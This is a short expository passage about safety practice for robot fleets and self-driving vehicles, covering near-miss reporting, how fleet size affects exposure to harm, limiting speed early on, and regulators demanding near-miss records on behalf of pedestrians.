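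That reply is reasonable for a system with wide margins, good near-miss reporting and a fast response, but weak for a company that seldom reviews its recordings or can't say how many injuries its system prevents. Starting with a small fleet only partly helps. In the example above, where staff recognise 10% of harmless occurrences, a fleet of any size has a 34% chance that someone is hurt before they recognise the combination. A small fleet takes longer to reach that point, and its main advantage is that fewer people are exposed while engineers prepare a remedy.

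Severity matters as well as numbers. Discovering a hazard through a bruise from a slow robot is far less serious than discovering it through a death on the road, which is a reason to limit speed most strictly at the start, when developers know least. A hospital that buys delivery robots can demand the manufacturer's near-miss records in its contract, but a pedestrian has no contract with the company whose cars use her street, so a regulator would have to demand those records for her.
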